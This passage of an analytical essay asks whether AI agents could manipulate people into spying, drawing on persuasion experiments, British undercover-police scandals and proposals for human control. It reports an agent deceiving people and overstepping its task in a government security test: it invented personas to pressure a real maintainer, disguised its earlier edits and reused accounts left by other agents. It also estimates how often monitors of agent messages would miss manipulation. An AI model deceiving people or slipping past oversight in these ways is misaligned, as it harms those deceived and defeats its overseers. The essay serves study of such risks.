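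On political questions, models seem to persuade best by supplying many facts. In 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models argue about 707 issues with 76,977 British adults, using one of eight strategies chosen at random. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some psychological strategies did worse than that basic instruction, including recasting the argument in terms of the listener's moral values. Personalising the argument added less than half a point on average.

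That last result seems to be evidence against SCSP's plan to profile each target. However, the models had only details such as the person's age, politics and stated reasons for their opinion, with nothing about recent events like the death of a wife or a missed promotion.

The models' claims were often wrong. Automated checks rated 81 per cent of them as accurate overall, but the accuracy of a newer version of GPT-4o, one of the most persuasive models, fell from 78 to 62 per cent when it was instructed to use information. Persuasion of this kind is hard to classify as either honest argument or manipulation. The model offers what look like reasons, and the listener can examine them. But a developer who keeps the instruction because it works, without caring whether the claims are true, is close to Klenk's idea of a manipulator.

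In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, an overlapping team (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and 19 professional canvassers. They offered the experts prizes of up to £1,000. Participants weren't told whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points. The AI models moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than the canvassers did.

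The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours studying how it had beaten them. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims explained 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75 per cent. Listeners were hardly more likely to suspect a lie when more of the claims were false.

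If MARA answered every post within a second with 300 words, ALMOND would soon suspect that it was not a fellow specialist. To pass as human, MARA would have to write at a human pace. It would then lose most of its advantage over expert persuaders, though it could still argue as well as a coached debating champion.

The human persuaders' conversations also provide some evidence on whether rapport helps to persuade people. In 71 per cent of them, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, shared values or listening than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the others. But the conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, which is too short to form a friendship.

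### When the honest case is weak

All this evidence concerns questions where a persuader can find plenty of true things to say for either side. That may be why telling the larger Llama model to fabricate did not make it significantly more persuasive in the 2025 experiments. Lying should help more on questions where the facts favor the other side.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the ideal test. The researchers asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then told GPT-4o to argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. When the model was allowed to lie, it raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when arguing against, so it was about as good at misleading people as at correcting them.

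In a further experiment, the researchers told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It still lowered belief by 11.0 points when it argued against the theories, but raised belief by only 4.6 points when it argued for them. The instruction reduced the model's effect only slightly when it was arguing for the truth, but by nearly two-thirds when it wasn't. The comparison is imperfect because the two experiments used separate groups of people, and the model still made some false claims despite the instruction. But the comparison varies honesty while keeping the goal the same, which the experiments on manipulative cues did not do.

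The strength of the honest case also varies in recruitment. If an official is horrified to learn of a planned invasion, the service can tell her the truth about who it is, what she could prevent and how it would protect her, and lying might add little. But the service might also want routine information about trade talks from an official who has no quarrel with his government. If it were honest, it would be asking him to risk prison for a modest payment and a cause he doesn't share. A false flag, a feigned romance or a lie about the danger could make him much more likely to agree. If the conspiracy experiments are a guide, an AI agent rewarded for recruiting would gain most from deceiving the people who have the best reasons to refuse.

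Lies can also become less persuasive if people catch them. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz while a persuader tried to steer them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Human persuaders also earned money for succeeding. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, people chose it 45.7 per cent of the time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 35.4 per cent with a human. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2 per cent right, compared with 82.4 per cent when Claude argued for the right answer and 55.1 per cent when it argued for the wrong one.

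Claude's success at misleading people fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while its success at helping them did not clearly decline. People who stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one were less likely to follow its advice afterwards. The human persuaders' success at misleading people didn't decline like this, perhaps because Claude's long and very confident messages were easier to recognise as a tactic.

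People taking a quiz often know enough to spot a false claim, but a target who can't check who is writing to him may not catch the lie until he has handed something over.

### From opinions to actions

Recruiters want people to act, and the arguments that change opinions most are not always the ones that produce action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models ask British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, a conversation about the petition raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points compared with a conversation about something else. The researchers found no sign that the strategies that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures.

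Presenting facts about the issue changed opinions the most but increased signatures the least, by 16.2 points. Getting people to agree to steadily larger commitments increased signatures by 20.6 points, and helping them plan when and how to act increased them by 21.2. The largest increase, 23.7 points, came from letting the model combine all the strategies, which also included stirring emotions and asking people to imagine regretting not acting.

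The 7.5-point gap is a poor measure of what manipulation adds, because some of these strategies, such as helping a willing person make a plan, aren't manipulative. Facts about the issue alone also achieved about two-thirds as much as the combination. The gap therefore doesn't by itself justify adding psychological pressure to the facts when designing a recruiting agent, though it is large enough for reward training to favour the combined approach.

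The petition conversations worked mainly on people who already supported the cause. MARA looks for a similar situation, in which someone is already disillusioned but hasn't acted on it. An agent may not need to change such a person's beliefs.

An AI model also outperformed professionals at raising money, without any instruction to manipulate. In the charity part of the 2026 contest, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and a chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence. Claude Opus 4.6, which was told to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, increased it by 21.3 pence.

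These effects fade. After five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers detected no effect on a new donation after four and a half months. An intelligence service that needs a source for years could not rely on one persuasive conversation. However, someone who has handed over a secret document has already committed a crime, even if he no longer finds the argument convincing.

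### Influence outside paid conversations

In nearly all these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a subject the researchers had chosen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied more ordinary use. They built a chatbot resembling the commercial ones and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some of the chatbots to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other participants kept the ordinary version, and eight weeks later some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

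If the policy had gone to a vote, the eight weeks of covert argument would have moved the result by about 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The single open conversation would have moved it by 21 points. A more sensitive measure did detect an effect from the covert argument, about a tenth the size of the effect from the open conversation.

The chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten people never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features that encouraged talk about economics. When the subject did come up, the chatbot usually gave it a sentence or two. Velez and colleagues estimate that people who did receive the covert argument moved about a fifth as far as those who had the open conversation. People with the covert version were also slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and less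 willing to keep using it.

The open conversation was also much longer and entirely about the subject, so this result does not show that open argument works better than hidden influence. Another part of the study suggests that a hidden slant can work if people spend the conversation on the subject. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was told either to present it favourably or to be balanced. The slanted version shifted opinions nearly half as much as the open conversation about basic income later did, and some of the effect remained three weeks afterwards.

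Velez and colleagues conclude that the paid experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracies. Hackenburg and colleagues largely accept the reason, acknowledging that the sustained attention they paid for is hard to get elsewhere. The two teams' figures are compatible because the paid experiments measure how a persuasive conversation affects the person who has it, while the field experiment also captures how rarely such conversations happen.

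For elections, the second figure probably matters more, because a campaign has to persuade many people who aren't very interested. A recruiter can choose whom to approach, start with a subject they already care about, and succeed by persuading only a handful. ALMOND, for example, was complaining about research policy before MARA wrote anything. On the other hand, most people can ignore a stranger's message, and OpenAI found no sign that anyone had answered the supposed Hong Kong consultancy. A low reply rate would reduce the number of recruits but wouldn't protect the people who did reply.

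### What the experiments left out

None of these studies had an AI spend months cultivating one person. Velez and colleagues' participants used the same assistant for about three months, but it spent nearly all that time helping them with unrelated tasks. None of the studies tested whether an AI could use a feigned friendship or romance to get someone to do something dangerous. The companion chatbots came closest, by acting hurt when people left, but only to keep the conversation going.

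None of the studies chose people because they were vulnerable, and Sabour and colleagues screened out anyone who reported a mental or physical health condition. Even so, their participants with lower self-esteem were more likely to move to a harmful option in the financial dilemmas. This is weak evidence that manipulation works best on people who doubt themselves, because the sample was small and the researchers examined many traits.

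Manipulation could work much better on a few vulnerable people without noticeably changing the average results. Suppose it raises the success rate from 10 to 40 per cent among the most vulnerable 2 per cent of people and makes no difference to anyone else. The overall rate would rise by only 0.6 percentage points. Google DeepMind's experiments had about 1,100 people in each group for each topic. With groups of that size, chance alone would often produce a bigger difference, so the researchers would probably report that manipulation had no effect.

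The largest sacrifices in these experiments were a few pounds and a signature. People risking prison would be far more cautious, which should make all persuasion less effective but may weaken honest argument most. An honest recruiter has to tell the official about the risk of prison, while a manipulative one can hide it or use the official's affection to make it seem unimportant. Signing a petition carries no comparable danger, so the petition experiments can't show how much an agent would gain by concealing one.

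Researchers are unlikely to fill these gaps, because no ethics committee should let them befriend lonely people for months and then ask them to commit a serious crime. Akbulut and colleagues used fictional funds and supplements partly because they thought causing real harm in an experiment would be indefensible. Markus Wolf evidently thought feigned love was worth the effort, but nobody knows how many of the secretaries his men seduced would have agreed to an honest request. An intelligence service that used an AI agent for recruitment would collect more relevant evidence than these researchers, but it would learn whether manipulation works better only if it also tried honest requests on similar people.

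## What restrains a human officer, and what restrains a model

An officer who knows that feigning love works may still refuse to do it. SCSP's warning relies on this, because its fourth premise is that nothing restrains an AI agent the way conscience restrains an officer. SCSP argues that an AI lacks this restraint because it feels neither empathy nor remorse, but it assumes without argument that conscience restrains officers.

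### What might stop an officer

Suppose an officer learns that the official he is cultivating has just lost his wife, and sees that this would be a good week to write. He may hold back because he thinks it wrong to exploit the man's grief, or simply because he feels sorry for him. He may expect his colleagues to think less of him, or fear for his job if the service forbids such approaches. He may also be too busy, since one officer can court only a few people at a time. If he is considering a threat instead, he may remember being taught that coerced sources are unreliable.

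Of the restraints on a human officer, only conscience and pity depend on his caring about the official. The others would also work on a callous officer, but not in every case. Fear of dismissal, for example, is weaker when he is unlikely to be caught.

### Undercover police in Britain

British police officers who lived under false names among political activists provide a well-documented test of these restraints. They were gathering information, not recruiting sources, but they did it by winning people's trust over months or years, as SCSP's agent would. Most of the evidence concerns the Special Demonstration Squad (SDS), a secret unit of London's Metropolitan Police that operated from 1968 to 2008. Some of its officers began sexual relationships with women who did not know they were police, a real example of the feigned romance in case B.

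The Undercover Policing Inquiry, a public inquiry, published its *Tranche 1 Interim Report* in 2023. The report covers the years up to 1982 and describes the relationships as a "perennial feature" of the squad from the mid-1970s onwards.

The risk to their careers did not stop these officers. Richard Clark joined the squad in 1974 and infiltrated a movement that wanted British troops out of Northern Ireland. He had sexual relationships with at least two activists, and probably four. His superior, Geoffrey Craft, believed that the police strictly prohibited sex on duty, and the Inquiry thought Clark must have realised that he could lose his job if he was discovered. Clark told a fellow officer about two of the women, but Craft never found out. The threat of dismissal seems to have made Clark careful about whom he told.

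Colleagues didn't stop them either. Undercover officers met twice a week in safe houses, and one who used the name Graham Coates recalled others teasing Clark about a sexual encounter with an activist. Coates found the jokes offensive and thought the work was stressful enough without such entanglements. In hindsight, he believes officers needed much stricter guidance because of the harm to individuals and families. Jokes like these were more likely to make the behaviour seem normal than to shame anyone out of it.

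One manager, Angus McIntosh, saw that relationships could expose the operation and damage officers' careers, but nobody considered the likely effect on the women. When officers suggested fake girlfriends, managers looked into the idea and judged it impractical, and the Inquiry found that they did nothing else.

Some of the officers evidently had feelings for the women. One, who called himself Jim Pickford, told a colleague that he had fallen in love with a woman in the group he was watching and wanted to tell her who he was. The squad withdrew him, and she later became his third wife. Vincent Harvey told an activist known as Madeleine a sad life story, most of it invented to discourage questions, and had a sexual relationship with her for up to two months in 1979. More than 40 years later, too late to protect her, he accepted that he had done wrong and expressed what may be sincere regret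 for the injury to her.

Conscience also depends on noticing that something is wrong. Sir John Mitting, who chairs the Inquiry, thought the great majority of the squad's officers and managers worked conscientiously and believed they were acting lawfully and in the public interest. Yet he concluded that the squad's ends did not justify its means, even leaving aside the sexual relationships. Officers routinely befriended people under false names, entered their homes, took positions in their organisations and used the identities of dead children. He believed the squad would soon have had to close if the public had known about these methods.

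### How far the failure went

The relationships were apparently not a deliberate method during these years. The Inquiry found no proof that officers generally used them to gain acceptance, and thought managers would have disapproved. SCSP's premise therefore still partly holds, because SCSP fears software that calculates that feigned love will work, whereas many of these officers seem to have acted on desire or affection, motives that software may not have.

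Later cases make that defence harder to make. Mark Kennedy, a married officer who infiltrated environmental and other campaign groups, began a sexual relationship with the activist Kate Wilson in 2003. It lasted until 2005, and they remained close until 2010, when she learned who he was. *Wilson v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis & Anor* (Boyd, Zellick and Lieven, 2021) records that the police admitted that Kennedy had used the relationship to obtain intelligence and that his deception amounted to inhuman and degrading treatment. Kennedy's supervisor knew that he and Wilson were close and should have asked whether they were sleeping together. The supervisor later said he had deleted and changed entries in his own logs, but not for any improper purpose.

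The police had conceded much of the case, but the judges went further. According to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Press Summary* (2021), senior officers knew about the relationship, chose not to know, or negligently failed to follow up clear signs of it. The Tribunal added that the case was "not just" about one renegade officer.

The Justice Gap's *The uncertain future of the Spycops inquiry*, published in October 2026, describes an internal Metropolitan Police report, probably written in 2014 or 2015, that listed 24 alleged relationships involving 19 undercover officers. The report acknowledged that officers had formed relationships both to strengthen their cover and "for their own gratification". If a woman didn't already know that her former partner had been a spy, the force chose not to tell her. The Inquiry has since identified seven more officers, and a group representing the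 women believes that police spies deceived at least 60 of them.

If all these allegations are true, 26 officers had such relationships. International Business Times UK's *UK Police Spies Who Infiltrated Activist Groups Could Face Charges* (2026) gives a total of 139 undercover officers over more than four decades, so that would be nearly one in five. This estimate is rough because the two counts may not cover exactly the same units and some relationships may never have come to light. An officer who used the name Dave Evans told police investigators in 2013 and the Inquiry in 2022 that he had had no such relationships. He admitted one in July 2026, after a member of the public came forward.

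The Inquiry is unfinished, and Mitting has not yet drawn general conclusions about how officers and managers regarded deceitful relationships. Hodge Jones & Allen's *Undercover Policing Inquiry*, a guide by a law firm representing many of the people involved, says that closing statements are due in February 2027 and another interim report later that year. In July 2026 the government opened a consultation, *Future of the Undercover Policing Inquiry* (2026), on the form of the remaining work. Prosecutors are considering whether to charge 12 former officers over alleged wrongdoing linked to the undercover operations.

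The police no longer defend the relationships. In an apology quoted in GhanaWeb's *Married and manipulating police spy faces inquiry*, Jon Savell, a senior Metropolitan Police officer, called them "abusive, deceitful, manipulative".

Intelligence services have also broken their own rules. SCSP's principles allow officers to lie to adversaries but not to the courts, which can't restrain a service that misleads them. Lawless (2026) reported in *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts* that a tribunal had found that MI5, Britain's domestic security service, repeatedly gave "a false account" in a case about a neo-Nazi informer. A woman who accused the informer, her former partner, of abuse had brought a legal claim over his treatment of her. MI5 said under oath that it had never confirmed or denied that he worked for it, although one of its officers had told a BBC journalist that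 he did.

These examples show that a human officer cannot be relied on to reject manipulation. They come from scandals, so they overrepresent misconduct. Most undercover officers do not appear in the allegations, and some of the known cases date from the 1970s, when attitudes to women were different. Many officers would reject manipulation, but some would not, and their colleagues might well say nothing.

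### Trained values and shared faults

Developers train models to refuse some requests, using methods explained in a later section. The resulting values have some advantages over an officer's conscience. As far as anyone knows, an AI agent doesn't get lonely on a long deployment or want a promotion. If its training holds, it will refuse to feign love in its thousandth conversation as readily as in its first, and it may refuse things that some officers would do.

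But a model can refuse to take part in manipulation only if it recognises it. An officer drafting the supposed Hong Kong consultancy's letters would have known their purpose, but to ChatGPT they may have looked like ordinary recruitment. A service could split the work into innocent-looking pieces to get a model to help with a plan it would refuse if it saw the whole.

Copies of a model also share its faults. Suppose a service employs 100 officers, and each has a 5 per cent chance of being willing to feign love, independently of the others. On average five will be willing, and almost certainly fewer than 20. If the service instead runs 100 copies of one model, and there is a 5 per cent chance that training left the model willing, the average is still five, but either none of the copies will be willing or all of them will. The service is therefore usually better off with the copies, but occasionally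 far worse off. A shared fault is also easier to correct, because retraining the model changes every copy, whereas a service has to deal with its officers one at a time.

Both halves of the comparison are less clear in practice. Officers pick up faults from each other. By early 1974, SDS officers routinely searched public records for a child who had died and took the child's name. No surviving manager could tell the Inquiry when or why the practice had started, and, with two possible exceptions, there was no evidence that anyone had asked whether it was proper. Copies of a model can behave differently from one another because their wording and choices vary each time they run, so a fault they all share may appear in only some runs.

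### The agent that invented identities

A British government test in July 2026 provides an example of this tendency. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, gave agents a difficult computer security exercise on simulated networks, running it 122 times with seven models. To measure the models' full capabilities, it gave them access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

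AISI's *Incident Report* describes an agent, running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, that decided to try to get harmful code into a real open-source software project, where people called maintainers decide which changes to accept. The agent researched the maintainers, invented several people, and used them to press a real maintainer to approve its code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered taking on another identity. It also sent deceptive messages directly to other people.

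Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. AISI concluded that the deception was a by-product of pursuing the task. It said it had never before seen these risks appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped all the runs within about an hour. The investigation found no resulting harm in the real world, but AISI acknowledged that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

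The agent was trying to get code approved, not to recruit a spy, but its method was manipulative by most of the definitions above. The maintainer could not see that one program was behind all the messages, or what its goal was. Inventing several people can also make support look wider than it is, which exploits the tendency to copy others that Burkett recommends recruiters use. Unlike MARA, this agent invented its false identities without a designer's help.

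AISI found 19 unsanctioned acts in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models committed none in their 44 runs combined. A service's choice of model could therefore make a large difference.

The percentages deserve little weight because most of the acts belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, and not all of them involved deceiving a person. The runs were also not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same exercise, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. The agents could therefore pick up bad practices from one another, as the undercover officers could, even though the agents never met.

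### What the incident leaves uncertain

AISI can't be sure when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test, and its analysis so far is mixed. If the agent thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, the incident is weaker evidence that it was willing to deceive a real person, but the maintainer would have been no safer. An agent working for an intelligence service might make the same mistake, since its developers would probably have trained and tested it on simulated targets.

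The task may also have pushed the agent towards extreme measures. In some runs, faulty instructions led it to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the exercise. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks encourage models to break rules, but this doesn't fully explain what happened, because the agent also broke rules in runs where it had what it needed to solve the exercise properly. Recruitment would often be similarly difficult, especially when the honest case for spying is weak.

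A further reason for caution is that AISI tested the models without the filters meant to stop cyber misuse. The public could not use the models in the configurations tested, and AISI has no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing. But it is not clear that the filters would catch a false friendship, and an intelligence service might ask a developer to remove any filter that got in the way of covert work.

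SCSP's warning applies to agents without explicit limits, and this agent lacked the relevant ones. AISI had not told it to avoid deceiving people or to stay off the open internet. AISI said it had not been clear that models already trained to behave well needed such instructions. That training was not enough in this incident, but we don't know whether an instruction would have been, because AISI did not compare runs with and without one. AISI's remedies are mostly outside the model: tighter control of internet access, monitoring during the test, and exercises that assume an agent may exceed its remit.

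### What is left of the premise

The restraints on officers and agents differ as follows.

| Restraint | On an officer | On an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Conscience | Stops many officers, but may miss a wrong that has become routine | Trained values can do similar work, but a fault in them affects every copy |
| Empathy | Can prevent cruelty, but affection can also draw an officer in | None, if software feels nothing |
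| Colleagues | May object, look away or join in | None, unless the service has people or other software watching |
| Career risk | Deters some and makes others secretive | The service can retrain or withdraw the model, which has no livelihood to lose |
| Limited time | Allows only a few targets at once | Hardly any limit |
| Belief that coerced sources are unreliable | Discourages threats | Has an effect only if the agent's objective counts later results |

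Whether the missing empathy matters depends on what empathy is for. If it is meant to protect the target, only behaviour counts. A widower is as safe with an agent that reliably leaves him alone as with an officer who leaves him alone out of pity, and safer than with an officer who pities him but writes to him anyway.

It is hard to know whether an agent is reliable. An officer who feels sorry for a widower will probably also feel sorry for a man whose son has gone missing, even if no rule mentions missing sons. People predict each other's behaviour in new situations partly by assuming that others have feelings like their own. They can't safely assume this about software, so an agent's good record with widowers is weaker evidence than an officer's of how it will treat the missing son's father. A good record with one model also may not carry over to the next. AISI had judged open internet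 access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admitted that it had not reconsidered quickly enough as models became more capable.

Feeling also matters after the harm is done. Harvey could tell the Inquiry that he regretted what he had done to Madeleine, and she could decide how much that mattered to her. An agent could write a better apology, but if it feels nothing, the apology expresses no regret. The people who deployed it would have to answer for what it did.

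The fourth premise is therefore too strong. Training does restrain models, and AISI found no unsanctioned act in 112 of its 122 runs. A weaker version still holds, and it is enough to support SCSP's warning: when a task is hard and nobody has set explicit limits, a model's trained values may fail to stop it from deceiving people. The weaker version doesn't establish that an agent would manipulate people more often than an officer, because nobody has compared the two on the same work.

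The stronger reason to restrain agents more tightly is the number of people they could reach. In 1976 a police working party recommended keeping at least 12 SDS officers in the field, and a squad of roughly that size intruded on the lives of many hundreds of people between 1968 and 1982. If SCSP is right about what its agent could do, the software could talk to that many people at once.

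## Human approval and monitoring while the agent works

If software held hundreds of these conversations at once, somebody would have to watch what it wrote. SCSP proposes "meaningful human control", meaning that an accountable officer makes the final decision at every critical point in an operation. The phrase comes from the debate about weapons that choose their own targets, and the campaigners who introduced it wanted closer supervision than SCSP does.

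### Meaningful human control

In 2013 the British government assured Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by the British campaign group Article 36, objected that this could mean very little, since a human sets at least some limits for even the most autonomous weapon. The Ministry of Defence had already argued that an unmanned aircraft could lawfully fire based on its own sensors if it properly assessed the legal principles. Article 36 wanted meaningful control over each individual attack. The operator would have to know why the system had suggested the target and what the weapon would do there, act to start the attack, and answer for the result. The group thought control stopped being meaningful when a system carried out several attacks that each needed separate thought.

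UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, later observed that people were using the phrase without specifying whether the human should control the weapon system, its critical functions or each attack. In recruitment, the equivalents are the whole operation, its main decisions and each message. Governments have not settled the question even for weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and others in November prevented the conference from opening negotiations on a binding treaty. The conference gave experts two years to draft a text that may or may not be binding.

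In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) developed a philosophical theory of meaningful human control. They argue that a human's presence is not enough, because someone who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on controls very little. They propose two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system responds reliably to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons, even in situations that differ from its tests. One of their examples is a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies by looking for snow in the background. It did well until it was given a photograph of a husky in the snow. A recruiting agent could fail in the same way. Suppose its designers want it to leave grieving people alone, and it passes every test because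 all the test profiles contain the word "widower". It might still write to a man whose son has just died.

Tracing means that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this fails when programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will take responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. In a recruitment operation, the engineers might know that training had made the agent good at finding lonely people, while the officer responsible for it thought it was merely friendly.

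Neither condition requires a person to approve every action as it happens. Designers can also keep a system away from situations it handles badly, for example by giving self-driving cars their own lanes. A service could similarly take recently bereaved people off its list of targets.

A system can meet both conditions and still be used to do wrong. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, the weapon is under meaningful human control and the commander is guilty. The same would be true of a service that ordered its agent to exploit grief. Meaningful human control safeguards against manipulation that nobody chose, the kind SCSP warns about, but not against a service that chooses to manipulate.

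### What SCSP reserves for people

SCSP defines meaningful human control in nearly the same two-part way. It would require a person to take responsibility for at least four kinds of decision:

- the final choice of a target
- the formal decision to recruit
- giving a source a high-risk task
- any action that carries significant legal, diplomatic or moral risk

The system would log every message, recommendation and action. With each message, the agent would also write a short rationale, hidden from the target, such as "he seemed hesitant about money, so I reassured him about payment". A named "Responsible Officer", such as the head of the CIA station, would be accountable for the operation. A counterintelligence reviewer, the "Digital CI Officer", would vet plans and approve each recruitment. Officers would follow the conversations on a console that displayed the software's confidence and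 its estimate of the target's mood, and could take over with one click.

The named officer partly meets the tracing condition, provided that he or she understands the software. The proposals do less to meet the tracking condition, because SCSP also says that the agent "may autonomously engage potential sources" before the sign-off on recruitment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines the usual terms for these arrangements. A person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors and steps in when something goes wrong, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall results. SCSP's officer would be in the loop when the agent selects a target and when it recruits him, but only on the loop during the weeks or months between.

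Suppose that in case A an officer approves the official as a target in March, his wife dies in May, and the agent writes to him that week. He has already been selected but has not been recruited or given a task, so only the rule about moral risk could stop the message, and only if someone noticed the risk. SCSP's console would alert an officer "if the AI detects something that requires approval", which leaves the agent to judge its own message. An agent trained by reward might learn to write to people after funerals without learning that this raises a moral question. If the official then agreed to spy, the officer would see that he had been told truthfully which service was approaching him and what it wanted, and might find nothing wrong in the file.

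In case B, the official has been in love for months by the time anyone asks for approval to recruit him. An officer who reads the log can refuse, but can't undo the deception. The service then has to break off the romance or tell him the truth, and his own government may already have noticed the contact. The officer is also less likely to refuse at this stage, because it would mean losing a willing source and months of work.

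SCSP compares its sign-offs to current practice, in which junior officers need a senior officer's approval before launching an operation. But after approval, the junior officer still chooses every sentence, and some would choose not to write in the week of a funeral. If software writes the sentences, that judgement is lost unless the service provides for it elsewhere in the process.

### Approving tactics or messages

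An officer could approve the tactics the agent may use with each person. For ALMOND, the officer might allow a false name, discussion of research ethics and an offer of paid consultancy. The agent would have to ask before trying anything else, including any mention of family or affection. A list of permitted tactics is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because it rules out by default any new tactic that the agent discovers through training.

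This would take perhaps a dozen decisions per target. SCSP recommends a related measure, that government lawyers review once the deceptive tactics the service plans to use. But they would check whether the tactics were legal, and a legal tactic can still be cruel. Approval by tactic also depends on somebody recognising when the agent uses a tactic that isn't on the list. A feigned romance may begin as ordinary friendliness and reach a declaration of love only after weeks of small steps. For case A, the list would have to cover when the agent may write as well as what it may say.

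Alternatively, an officer could approve each message before the agent sends it, which is the closest equivalent to Article 36's control over each attack. This is more practical in recruitment than in combat. A missile defence system may have seconds to respond, but ALMOND would not find it strange to wait until the next morning for a reply on a message board. The main drawback is that reviewing every message takes up officers' time.

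### How much reviewers could read

Suppose the agent holds 200 conversations and sends 10 messages a day in each. An officer who spends 30 seconds on every message would need 16.7 hours, or more than two full working days, to review one day's 2,000 messages. Thirty seconds is also too short to look back over the previous two weeks of a conversation, where the evidence of gradual manipulation would be.

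Reading a random 5 per cent of the messages would take only 50 minutes. Suppose 8.8 per cent of all messages contain a manipulative cue, as Gemini's replies did in Google DeepMind's policy experiments when it had a hidden goal but no orders to manipulate. The agent would then send 176 such messages a day, and the sample would include about nine of them. Each target would receive about six in a week, which is about how long ALMOND took to offer a secure channel. The chance that a reviewer had read at least one of those six would be only about one in four. Sampling can therefore give a reasonable estimate of how often an agent manipulates people, but it does little to protect any one target.

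A second program could read everything and pass suspicious messages to an officer. Suppose this monitor catches 80 per cent of the messages that contain a cue and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. Out of 1,000 messages, 88 contain a cue, and the monitor flags 70 of these and misses 18. It also flags 46 harmless messages, so about three in five of its 116 flags are correct. For the full 2,000 messages a day, the three methods compare as follows.

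| What the officer reads | Time per day | Messages with cues that the officer sees, out of 176 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 16.7 hours | 176 |
| A random 5 per cent | 50 minutes | About 9 |
| Only what the monitor flags | 1 hour 56 minutes | About 141 |

The monitor makes far better use of the officer's time, though 35 manipulative messages a day would still get through. If manipulation were rarer, with only 1 per cent of messages containing a cue, about one flag in seven would be real. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a review of research on how people use automated aids, notes that false alarms often lead people to stop using them. An officer who had dismissed six harmless messages in a row might well dismiss the seventh, even if it were manipulative.

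An 80 per cent catch rate may be optimistic. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* compared a language model's labels with two researchers' labels for the tactics and hidden motives in 100 of a chatbot's replies. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the model's agreement with the researchers ranged from 0.01 to 0.11. The researchers' agreement with each other was only 0.35 to 0.49, so part of the difficulty is that people disagree about what counts as manipulation.

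A service's monitor would have an easier task in some ways, because it would only have to flag a message as suspicious, without naming the tactic, and the service would already know the agent's objective. But even a perfect monitor would not flag the letter in case A if it checked each message on its own. It would also need the official's profile and the date of the funeral.

The service could instead hold fewer conversations. If it took on only 20 targets because it could rescue no more than 20 people, an officer could read every message in an hour and 40 minutes. Approving each message becomes impractical mainly at a scale that is already hard to reconcile with the duty of care. But limiting the number of targets would remove much of the appeal of using software, since SCSP wants the agent because it can talk to so many people.

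### Reviewers who defer to the software

These calculations assume that an officer who reads a manipulative message will recognise it and stop it. Research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, gives reasons to doubt this. People follow wrong advice from software and overlook problems it fails to flag. An officer who reads only flagged messages cannot catch the manipulative ones that the software missed.

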